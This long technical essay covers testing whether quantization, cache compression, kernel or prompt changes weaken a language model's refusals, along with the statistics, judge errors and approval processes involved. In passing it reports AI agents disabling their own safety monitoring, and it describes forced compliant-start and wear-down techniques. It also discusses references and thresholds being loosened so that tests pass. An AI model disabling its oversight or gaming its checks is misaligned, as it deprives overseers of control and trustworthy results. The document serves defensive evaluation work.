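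The largest models had about 7 billion parameters. AI judges labelled the answers, and no human checked the labels. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%. All nine versions kept their classification, so the quirks of one judge probably don't explain the result.

The cause of the drop is less certain, because Kadadekar ran the different formats in different programs. Part of the drop could come from a changed chat template, for example. A quality score also rose by eight points when the weights lost precision, which suggests that more than rounding was involved. The cause hardly matters to a developer about to release such a version, because the refusals are missing either way. But nine out of 45 is not a good estimate of how often rounding alone removes refusals.

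### Evidence from other researchers and larger models

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization made one model more cautious and another more likely to produce harmful content in one test. The standard 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious without becoming better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya forced both versions to start their answers with eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version went on to give harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often. A third model did not change significantly in either test.

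Kadadekar and Kaya also got different results for the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, and the same method, AWQ. Kadadekar's version refused 22.7 points less often than its baseline, while Kaya's complied only 1.0 point more often, which could easily be chance. They used different prompts and software, so both results may be right. The name of a format therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular version will behave.

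Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Kaya added random errors as large as the real rounding errors to the original weights of each of the two affected models, using six patterns per model. The average effects were close to zero (+0.4 and −1.1 points). Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and doubling the real errors made the effect larger. With half the real error, Llama 3.2 3B predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before but complied 5.8 points less often. A developer who checked only how well the model predicts text would probably have missed this change.

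Prasad and Pal (2026) report more reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. In seven of the nine models they tested, 4-bit weights left the success rate of attacks unchanged or lower. The clearest harm was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested 11 larger models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They compressed the cache where inference code stores its results for earlier tokens, and left the weights unchanged. The table shows the share of originally refused requests that the models complied with after compression.

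| Model | Cache format | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4-bit | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, served with vLLM | 8-bit (E4M3) | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, served with vLLM | 8-bit (E5M2) | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2-bit | 98.4% |

The two vLLM results are the most relevant to production because operators use these settings. The two formats have the same number of bits, but E5M2 keeps fewer significant digits. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Larger models were somewhat better protected. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals at 4 bits. The 72-billion-parameter model failed at 2 bits, which is much lower than most operators would choose, so it is unclear how the largest models behave at ordinary precision.

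Like compression, approximating the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer can affect safety. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* covers seven techniques for doing this and reports a consistent loss of safety across ten models, with little loss of usefulness.

### The paired test

Since neither the type of change nor the quality scores predict the effect on refusals, the developer has to compare the new version with the old one directly. The most efficient way is to give both versions the same prompts:

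1. Choose the prompts, the judge and the equivalence margin before seeing any results.
2. Add harmless controls. Ordinary questions with known answers show whether the change disturbs all outputs or mainly refusals. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, show whether the model now refuses too much.
3. Run both versions in the production configuration, with the same hardware, kernels, batch sizes, chat template, system prompt and filters that users will get.
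4. Measure the noise floor by running the old version again under a harmless variation, such as a different server load.
5. Have the judge label the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
6. Ask people to read the flips, along with a random sample of the pairs that the judge labelled the same.
7. Compare the net change with the margin.

Controls and human review can completely change the conclusion, as another study by the same researcher shows. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size, which alters the order of addition, also alters refusals. At first it seemed to affect safety in particular, because in three small models at temperature 0 the judged outcome changed for 0.51% of safety comparisons and 0.14% of controls. A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 were genuine.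 In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the automatic scoring had misread one of the answers. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, close to the apparent rate for the controls.

A larger comparison across 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than ability. Safety outcomes flipped 0.94 times as often as the controls, and more flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than the other way (81). Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often its text changed at all, whether or not the judged outcome did (a correlation of 0.91). A developer can count changed texts without a judge.

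Kadadekar then reran 55 candidate flips from the first experiment. With ordinary vLLM, 22 of them flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels, none did, and the text of every answer stayed the same. This is good evidence that the ordinary kernels caused the flips, at least for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on one type of GPU. The 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how common flips are, because these prompts had already flipped once.

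The batching results come from small models, and one person did all the reviewing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), by Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, partly supports them with results from a larger model. The team ran Llama 3.1 8B a second time, in another engine, on another type of GPU and on one GPU instead of eight. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its benchmark scores flipped, with no significant change in accuracy. This confirms that harmless changes flip individual outcomes, but the benchmarks measured ability, so they don't show how often such changes flip refusals.

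### Eight flips in 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful prompts to the old and new code, with these invented results:

| | New code refuses | New code complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Old code refuses** | 950 | 6 |
| **Old code complies** | 2 | 42 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 95.6% to 95.2%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, ignores the 992 prompts whose outcome stayed the same. If the change had no net effect, each of the eight flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to two is

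p = 2 × (28 + 8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 74/256 ≈ 0.29,

where 28, 8 and 1 are the numbers of ways in which six, seven or all eight flips can go towards compliance. The factor of two covers equally uneven splits towards refusal. Kübler and colleagues leave it out because they look only for deterioration, which would give 0.14. Neither value is below the usual limit of 0.05. With only eight flips, the two-sided test would be significant only if all eight went the same way.

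It would be tempting to conclude that the change had no effect on refusals, but the test doesn't support that. To see why, the developer needs the range of net changes that are compatible with the data. If b prompts flip to compliance and c flip to refusal out of N, the net change is (b − c)/N. Its standard error is

√{[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N} = √{[0.008 − 0.004²] / 1,000} ≈ 0.0028,

or 0.28 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.28, which runs from about −0.2 to +1.0 points. The new code may be slightly safer than the old, or it may answer almost one more harmful request in every 100.

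If the developer had chosen an equivalence margin of 0.5 points, the change would fail the test, because the interval extends well beyond that margin. Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval, which here runs from about −0.1 to +0.9 and gives the same result. The formula is only approximate with so few flips, but the interval exceeds the margin by so much that a more exact method would be unlikely to change the result.

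As with the climate tests, if a change passes whenever a test finds no significant difference, a weak test will pass nearly every change. Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect refusals and found no significant overall effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 points or more, and 28 of the 31 flips were towards the unsafe answer. With an equivalence margin, too little data fails the change, because the interval is too wide to fit within the margin.

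Pairing makes the interval much narrower. If the developer had treated the two refusal rates as coming from unrelated sets of prompts, the standard error would have been 0.94 points instead of 0.28.

The developer has to set the margin by deciding how much additional harm would be acceptable, which a statistical method can't determine. The developer may want a tighter margin for biological weapons than for copyright. Kaya used five percentage points, which was reasonable for finding out whether quantization has a large effect. That would be very loose for a popular service, because it could allow 50 more answers for every 1,000 harmful requests.

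### How many prompts are enough

The number of prompts depends on the margin and on how many outcomes flip by chance. Suppose the change really has no net effect, and the developer wants an 80% chance that the upper end of the 95% interval will be below the margin. The required number is approximately

N ≈ 7.85 × f / m²,

where f is the share of prompts that flip in either direction and m is the margin. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 95% interval with the 80% chance of passing.

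| Share of prompts that flip | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2,500 | 630 | 160 |
| 3% | 9,400 | 2,400 | 590 |
| 10% | 31,000 | 7,800 | 2,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. Noise also increases that number. In Kaya's forced-start test, 8-bit versions of the three models changed the judged outcome of 3% to 10% of prompts, with no significant net change. Removing harmless variation, for example with batch-invariant kernels, can therefore reduce the number needed by thousands, though part of the test still has to use the production kernels.

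A test with no flips does not rule out a low flip rate. By the same formula as for leaked reasoning, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate after n prompts without a flip is about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.1%, which could still mean 1,000 changed outcomes in a million similar requests. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require 30,000 prompts without a flip. The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test.

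### Prompts near the refusal boundary

Models refuse some requests so firmly that they still refuse them after a small disturbance. Prompts that a model only just refuses are more sensitive, so a developer can learn more from the same number of them.

A developer can find borderline prompts by sampling the old model repeatedly and keeping those it handles inconsistently. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. In one model examined more closely, 89% of the copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Keeping only the most unstable prompts overall would therefore produce a test mostly about copyright, so it is better to choose the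 least stable prompts within each type of harm.

Kübler and colleagues used the same idea to shorten an ability benchmark of 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions whose score never changed. This removed almost half the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips that 4-bit weights caused. The method assumes that a code change acts like noise, which is more accurate for rounding than for bugs. If a bug drops the system prompt, the model may start to answer requests that it used to refuse every time. A safety test should therefore also include prompts that the original model always refuses.

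Kaya's forced starts bring plain harmful requests closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance. When Qwen2.5-3B began its own answers, the original complied with 1.6% of these requests and the 4-bit version with 4.3%. With eight compliant tokens already placed at the start of each answer, the rates were 18.0% and 24.2%. Forced starts make the difference easier to see, but they don't measure what ordinary users would experience. This is true of any set of borderline prompts, so the developer should set a separate margin for them and estimate the effect on users from a more typical sample.

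### Errors by automatic judges

Developers have to use software to label thousands of answers. The simplest software looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It can badly mislabel answers when a model refuses in unusual words, or apologises and then complies. Kadadekar measured the refusal rate of one compressed version of Mistral 7B with both phrase matching and an AI judge, and the two results differed by 65 percentage points.

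AI judges are better, but they still disagree with one another. Two of them gave the same label to 89.1% of Larsen's answers, about the same as in Kadadekar's quantization study. That may be good enough to tell a cautious model from a reckless one, but it is a serious problem for a developer looking for eight flips in 1,000. If a judge mislabels 1% of answers at random, about 2% of prompts will appear to flip even when nothing has changed, because either answer in a pair can be mislabelled. With 20 false flips in 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval would extend about 0.9 points on either side of the estimate, which is too wide for a margin of 0.5 points.

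The developer can avoid some false flips by reusing the first label when both versions produce exactly the same text, instead of running the judge again. The judge should also stay the same throughout the test and run on the old inference code. Otherwise the change under test could alter the judge as well as the model.

Systematic errors are worse because adding more prompts won't average them out. In the forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's AI judge found harmful content in 21.1% of answers, compared with 38.3% according to the human labels. The judge often missed answers that began to comply just before they reached the length limit. It estimated that quantization had increased the share of harmful answers by 6.2 percentage points, while the estimate from the human labels was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

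Reading only the flips that the judge reported would have missed most of this gap. The human labels confirmed 43 of the 101 reported flips, 34 towards harm and nine away from it, which is a net change of only 4.4 points across 562 prompts. The other 15 points came from a random sample of 50 pairs that the judge had labelled the same. Each of those pairs stood for several others in the full set, which is why the interval is so wide. Human readers can remove false flips by checking the reported ones, but they need to sample the remaining pairs to find flips that the judge missed. Having more than one reader would also help, since Kaya labelled all the answers alone.

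Some automatic judges do better. Xu and colleagues compared theirs with labels that human reviewers had agreed on and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kaya's judge scored between 0.50 and 0.60. A developer should measure agreement with human labels on answers from its own test, preferably borderline ones, because a judge's published score may not carry over.

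### One answer or several

Most services sample at a temperature above 0, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Prasad and Pal found that a higher temperature made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even when the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 0 matched the result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single answer matched 90.3% of the time, and using three answers raised the rate to about 95%.

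A small chance of compliance matters because users can try again. If a code change raises the chance from 0% to 5% for some prompt, a test that samples one answer will probably show a refusal both before and after the change. But a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting the harmful answer at least once.

Twenty answers to one prompt are less informative than one answer to each of 20 prompts, because they don't show how the model responds to other requests. The developer should calculate the compliance rate for each prompt, then base the confidence interval on how much those rates vary between prompts. McNemar's test would be invalid if it counted every answer as a separate prompt. For a fixed number of answers, using more prompts usually gives a better estimate of the overall compliance rate. Repeated answers are more useful for the most dangerous requests, where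 even a 5% chance of compliance would be unacceptable.

After a change to training code, the developer also has to allow for variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes safety tests in which the researchers repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds.

### Many tests at once

A developer will want separate results for weapons, self-harm, fraud and many other topics, perhaps in several languages. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Kaya used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Kübler and colleagues recommend combining results in more than one way. Pooling all the flips works best when a change does a little damage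 everywhere, while a test based on the largest drop better detects damage in a single area.

These corrections reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of a difference. They also make it easier for a harmful change to pass if the rule is to accept any change that shows no significant difference.

If a change must meet an equivalence margin in every category, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because a harmful change would have to pass in the category it damages. But harmless changes can often fail. A change with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent categories will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. A practical compromise is to set a tight margin for the whole set of prompts and somewhat looser ones for individual categories, with enough prompts in the most dangerous categories to keep their margins tight.

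Repeating a failed test until it passes makes it more likely that a harmful change will be accepted. A harmful change with a 5% chance of passing once has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer can decide in advance to run a larger second test after a borderline failure, but should then combine the results of both tests.

### Behaviour that short prompts do not reveal

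Most of the evidence above comes from single requests, and conversations can give different results. Xu and colleagues found that, with a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 75% of its refusals in conversations designed to wear down its resistance, while Mistral 7B lost none. On single requests, Qwen had lost 90.3% and Mistral 15.2%. The prompts were different, so this doesn't mean that conversations are safer, but a developer could not have predicted one set of figures from the other.

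Testing honesty also requires separate prompts and a separate check of the judge. The two AI judges in Kadadekar's quantization study agreed on 91.1% of answers to harmful requests but only 73.8% of answers to questions about truthfulness. To check whether the model's reasoning is still readable, the developer can compare monitorability scores from before and after the change, using tests like those OpenAI released.

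Long agent tasks are the hardest to cover. An agent that edits files and runs programs for hours may have to decide whether to ask permission before deleting something, or whether to admit that a test failed. Small changes in these decisions can add up over many steps. If new code gave an agent a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each step, about 18% of 200-step tasks would include at least one such action.

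Tasks that involve using tools take a lot of computing time, so test sets tend to be small. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 67 such tasks. Four tasks succeeded only with the 8-bit version and eight only with the 4-bit version, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.39). The 95% confidence interval for the net change in success rate is about 20 percentage points wide. The study measured task success, but a safety test of the same size would be just as imprecise.

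Pairing also works less well in long tasks. Once the two versions take different actions, they face different situations, and a later difference in conduct may have little to do with the code change. A developer can avoid this by recording tasks with the old version, stopping each one just before an important decision, and having both versions continue from that point. This takes much less compute than running whole tasks, and the results can be analysed with the same statistics as single prompts. It can't show whether the new version would get into dangerous situations more often, so the developer still needs some complete runs, with people reading the transcripts.

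## Approving, releasing and reversing a change

When a test shows a difference in output, the developer can reject the change, look for the cause before deciding, or accept the new output as the reference for later tests. Accepting it takes the least work, because the test then passes. It is also the hardest decision to correct, because later tests compare against the new output and no longer show the difference.

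If the developer expected bitwise identical outputs, any difference means the code does something unintended, and the change should wait until somebody finds the cause. If the developer expected different rounding, the pattern of the differences matters as well as their size. Rounding usually produces small differences in many tests, whereas a difference that appears only in long texts suggests a bug, even if it barely changes the average.

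A good explanation for a changed result leads to a prediction that the developer can check. In NeMo RL, NVIDIA's library for reinforcement learning, a change in the number of worker processes altered the data seed, so the developers revised a test threshold. A new seed could plausibly change the result because it changes how the run draws its data. To check this, a developer could restore the old seed and test the new code against the old threshold. If the test still failed, the seed would not be the whole explanation.

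### Golden values at NVIDIA

Megatron-LM's functional tests train a model for 100 steps and compare the results with stored golden values. These include the loss, the number of zeros in the gradient, the time per step and the memory used. NVIDIA's *Update golden values + relative-diff summary* gives AI coding assistants a procedure for replacing them. The assistant downloads the new values from a test run, and a script compares them with the last accepted values. For each quantity, the script computes

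d = average of (old − new) / old

over the steps that both runs share. The assistant then writes a summary for the people who review the change. As a rule of thumb, NVIDIA treats a value of d below about 0.0001 for the loss as noise and asks reviewers to concentrate on values of about 0.001 or more, whichever direction they go in.

Averaging signed differences can hide a real difference. Suppose the old loss was 2.00 at each of two steps, and the new loss is 2.02 at the first and 1.98 at the second. The loss has moved by 1% each time, ten times the level that should attract attention, but d is zero. The script also drops steps where a value is NaN or infinite, so a loss that became NaN would not affect d, though another test might catch it. Reporting the largest absolute difference at any step and the number of dropped steps would fix both problems.

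Even a well-measured loss is limited evidence that a change preserved behaviour. The two ForgeTrain models' losses differed by only 0.008%, which would count as noise under NVIDIA's rule, but their scores on a reasoning benchmark differed by 4.7 points.

Upgrading the software environment changes many golden values at once. NVIDIA's *Bump the PyTorch base image* warns that a new version brings new mathematical libraries and different kernel choices, which shift the results of a large fraction of the tests. NVIDIA expects this and advises engineers to refresh the values instead of investigating each test. In one upgrade, engineers replaced 78 files in a single pass.

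This is practical, since nobody could investigate 78 small differences before every upgrade. But a bug that slightly altered the results of three of those tests would be hard to notice among the other 75. Sorting the differences by size helps, as does checking a few affected tests against an independent implementation that doesn't share the upgraded kernels.

During an upgrade, a few tests usually hang, run out of memory or show a real numerical regression. NVIDIA tells engineers to report the problem, mark the test as broken and go ahead with the upgrade, to avoid mixing two changes. The test still exists, but its failures no longer block merges. That may be reasonable for a speed test, but safety tests need a stricter rule. If the broken test covered refusals, the developer would be releasing a change with a known safety problem.

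Engineers working on inference code face the same decision. After a vLLM project upgraded MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, one way of computing attention diverged on three of six test prompts, up from none before. WindChimeRan (2026), in *Update deterministic test golden tokens for MLX 0.31*, regenerated the test's stored tokens. This let the test pass again, but it doesn't show whether the new answers are as good.

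It is safer for a project's central test system to generate all references than for developers to supply their own. NVIDIA warns engineers not to edit golden values by hand. MaxText, an open-source training framework, stores a different type of reference, the list of operations that the compiler produces from the training code. MaxText's *HLO Graph Diff Verification Testing* describes a test that compiles the code without running it and compares the resulting list with the stored one. A reference that a developer generates on a personal computer can fail in the project's test system, where every software version is fixed. Generating references centrally also makes it harder for the author of a change to supply a convenient one.

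### Changing a threshold

A developer can also make a test pass by loosening its limit. One NeMo RL test measures how far the inference code's probabilities are from the training code's. RayenTian (2025), in *chore*, a change to the NeMo RL repository, tightened the limit from 1.05 to 0.001 to catch subtle faults earlier. NVIDIA's engineers usually expected a value below 0.001, so the old limit would have allowed a mismatch about a thousand times larger than normal.

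The library's developers have also loosened limits. In two nightly fine-tuning tests, they raised the highest permitted loss at step 20 to 2.05, from 2.03 in one and 1.98 in the other. A limit can be too strict, and people learn to ignore a test that constantly fails for no good reason. But changing a single number looks harmless. An automatic reviewer rated the change from 1.05 to 0.001 as trivial and estimated that a person would need five minutes to review it. Anyone who proposes a looser limit should have to show how much the result varies between runs of unchanged code. Otherwise the limit may be adjusted to fit whatever the latest code produces.

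### How small acceptances add up

NVIDIA's script compares new golden values only with the last accepted ones. Suppose each refresh raises the loss by 0.09% (an invented figure), just below the level at which reviewers are supposed to look closely.

| Refreshes so far | Difference from the previous reference | Difference from the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.45% |
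| 10 | 0.09% | 0.90% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

No single comparison would cause concern, but by the twentieth refresh the loss has moved by 18 times the amount that should attract attention. The same can happen to refusals. If ten changes each increased the share of harmful requests a model answers by 0.3 percentage points, each would fit within a margin of 0.5 points, but together they would add three points.

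If each change were as likely to help as to harm, the effects would partly cancel, and ten changes would typically add up to about 0.3 × √10, or 0.9 points. Developers can't count on the effects cancelling, though. Many optimisations save time or memory by giving up precision, so their effects may well be in the same direction.

To detect drift, the developer needs a second reference that stays fixed. Comparing a new version with the previous one shows which change caused a difference, while comparing it with the fixed reference shows the total effect of the changes so far. E3SM keeps its climate baseline through a series of roundoff changes for the same reason. For a released model, the natural choice is the version that went through the last full safety evaluation, because the evidence that the model is safe comes from that version.

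NVIDIA offers an option to refresh only the references of failing tests, which gives some protection against gradual drift. A passing test keeps its old reference, so small differences can accumulate until the test fails. A full refresh replaces every reference, including those of tests that were slowly drifting towards their limits. Even when only failing tests are refreshed, a test's reference changes once somebody accepts a failing result.

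To maintain a fixed reference, the developer has to either keep the old code runnable, along with its libraries and a suitable chip, or record enough outputs to make the old code unnecessary. Stored logits for a large set of texts are enough for comparing the forward pass. For refusals, the developer can store the old version's answers and have the current judge label them again, so that a change of judge is not mistaken for a change in the model.

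### Three product changes at Anthropic

The changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 show how much can get past a careful process. Anthropic had changed how its products used the model, not the model's weights or the inference code.

| Change | In effect | Problem | Why Anthropic released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits |
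| Cleared old reasoning when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again at every later turn | Reviews and tests did not reveal the bug |
| Told the model to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | Several weeks of testing showed no decline |

The reduction in reasoning effort was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic knew from its tests that quality would fall, but it misjudged how much users would mind. A better test would not have prevented this mistake, because the company still had to decide whether the loss was acceptable.

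The second change was supposed to save money by clearing old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it repeatedly, so the model kept losing the record of why it had taken its earlier actions and became forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle that long, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The bug also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of cache misses might therefore have revealed the problem before any test of the model's answers did.

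The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reversed the change. The earlier tests had been extensive but hadn't included that evaluation.

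Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get longer trials and gradual releases. The company also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have. These measures should help catch faults that appear only over time or under unusual conditions. The policy on trials is worded in terms of intelligence, but a change can weaken refusals without making the model less capable. It would make sense to apply the same policy to changes that could affect safety.

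### Who writes the code and who approves it

Reviewers have far more code to check than they did two years ago. Engineers at Anthropic were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). If engineers spent as much time reviewing as before, each line would get about a forty-fifth of the review time it used to get. vLLM, which merged 1,918 changes in June, has the same problem on a smaller scale.

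AI reviewers can do part of this work. After the caching bug, Anthropic gave its review tool the faulty changes again. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code repositories, but not with Opus 4.6. This suggests that better models and more context both help, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many others the tool would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

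Neither people nor AI agents should be able to approve their own changes. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

NVIDIA's *nightly-sync* shows how a project can limit an agent that changes code every night. The agent merges one branch of Megatron-LM into another, resolves conflicts, runs the tests and repairs what fails. It may never alter the file that determines who must review each part of the code, and a script stops it from uploading its work if that file differs. It may treat a test failure as an old one only if it finds the same failure in recent tests of the branch and records the evidence. Once the tests pass, it hands the merge to people for review.

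NVIDIA made the rule about the reviewers' file mainly to avoid unwanted review requests and conflicts between teams, but it also prevents the agent from choosing its own reviewers. The agent currently runs the script itself, so an agent that ignored its instructions could skip it. Enforcing the rule on the server would give stronger protection. Server enforcement would also better protect reference outputs, margins and safety prompts. An agent should be able to read some of these but should not have permission to change any.

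### When a changed model needs a new safety assessment

Developers' safety policies mostly concern new and more capable models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. New inference code for an existing model would rarely meet either condition.

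The policy's rules on safeguards can still apply to such code. Anthropic commits to either keeping its practices in line with the protections described in its reports or tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations, even temporary ones. If new inference code disabled a filter described in a report, the company would therefore have to disclose it, though usually in the next report, which could be months away. Security plans from October 2024, reproduced in Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), included mandatory review of production code. This review was meant to restrict access to the weights, not to check how the model behaves.

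OpenAI also links its decisions to capability. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, and OpenAI publishes its findings with each major model release (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Many changes to inference code happen between model releases, so these publications would not cover them individually. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, so these rules may soon change.

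The European Union has more detailed rules. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

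The Code's examples of such a change include further training, more computing power per answer and access to more tools, but not new inference code that runs the same weights. However, the test is whether the model's capabilities or tendencies have materially changed, and the Code counts training a model to refuse requests as a safety measure. On a natural reading, a new kernel would require a new assessment if it caused a large fall in refusals, but not if it only altered the rounding.

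A company that does not test whether a new kernel has affected refusals may have no grounds to think that anything has changed. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points that the company defines and justifies. A company could make every major release of inference code one of these points. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would stop holding, and could include the use of untested inference code among them. Using such code would then be an explicit reason to update the report.

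The Code also suggests who should check such decisions. One way to satisfy it is to make a senior executive responsible for monitoring risk, as long as that person does not also run research or product development. This separates oversight from development among executives, much as a rule against approving one's own code does among engineers.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. A manufacturer normally applies for permission to sell a device, but applying again for every update would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the manufacturer includes a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

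An earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the three parts of a plan:

- a detailed description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model and measure its performance
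- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

Such plans are optional. According to FDA slides, an authorised plan becomes a technological characteristic of the device, so the agency's approval includes the rules for changing the product.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for a class of changes, such as new attention kernels for a chip and number format already in use. The plan would fix the tests and margins before anyone saw the results, so that nobody would be tempted to loosen a margin after a change narrowly failed. Changes outside the plan, such as a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, would need a separate review.

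The comparison has limits. A device that looks for skin cancer has one task, and its makers can measure how often it is right. A chat model has no equivalent measure, so a plan for one would need many tests and would still leave gaps. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates, but if an AI developer approved its own plan, there would be no independent check. An outside reviewer could approve the plan once and then inspect a sample of the changes made under it.

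### An approval record for a new attention kernel

Suppose an AI agent writes a new attention kernel that makes a service 12% faster. All the figures in this example are invented. The weights, chat template, sampler and number format stay the same. Before any tests begin, the supervising engineer records the change as one that alters rounding but should preserve behaviour. The developer has already set the limits for this class of change, based on how much the old code's results vary with server load.

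The first attempt fails. The average divergence between the old and new logits is within its limit, but the divergence at a few positions, all in texts of more than 32,000 tokens, reaches 0.9 nats against a limit of 0.05. The agent had divided very long texts between cores incorrectly, and the kernel was skipping one of the pieces. The engineer rejects the change, and the failed attempt stays in the record. The agent then corrects the kernel, and the test system runs everything again because the corrected kernel is new code.

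| Test of the corrected kernel | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error relative to normal rounding error | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average divergence of logits | 0.0003 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| Largest divergence at any position | 0.05 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Net loss of refusals on 4,000 harmful prompts | 0.5 points | 0.05 points (95% interval −0.20 to 0.30) |
| Flips to compliance on 3,000 prompts about weapons | 0.2% | None (95% upper limit 0.1%) |
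| Net loss of refusals since the last full safety evaluation | 1 point | 0.45 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.89) |

On the 4,000 harmful prompts, 14 answers flipped to compliance and 12 flipped to refusal. The upper end of the interval for the net loss is 0.30 points, below the limit of 0.5, so the change passes.

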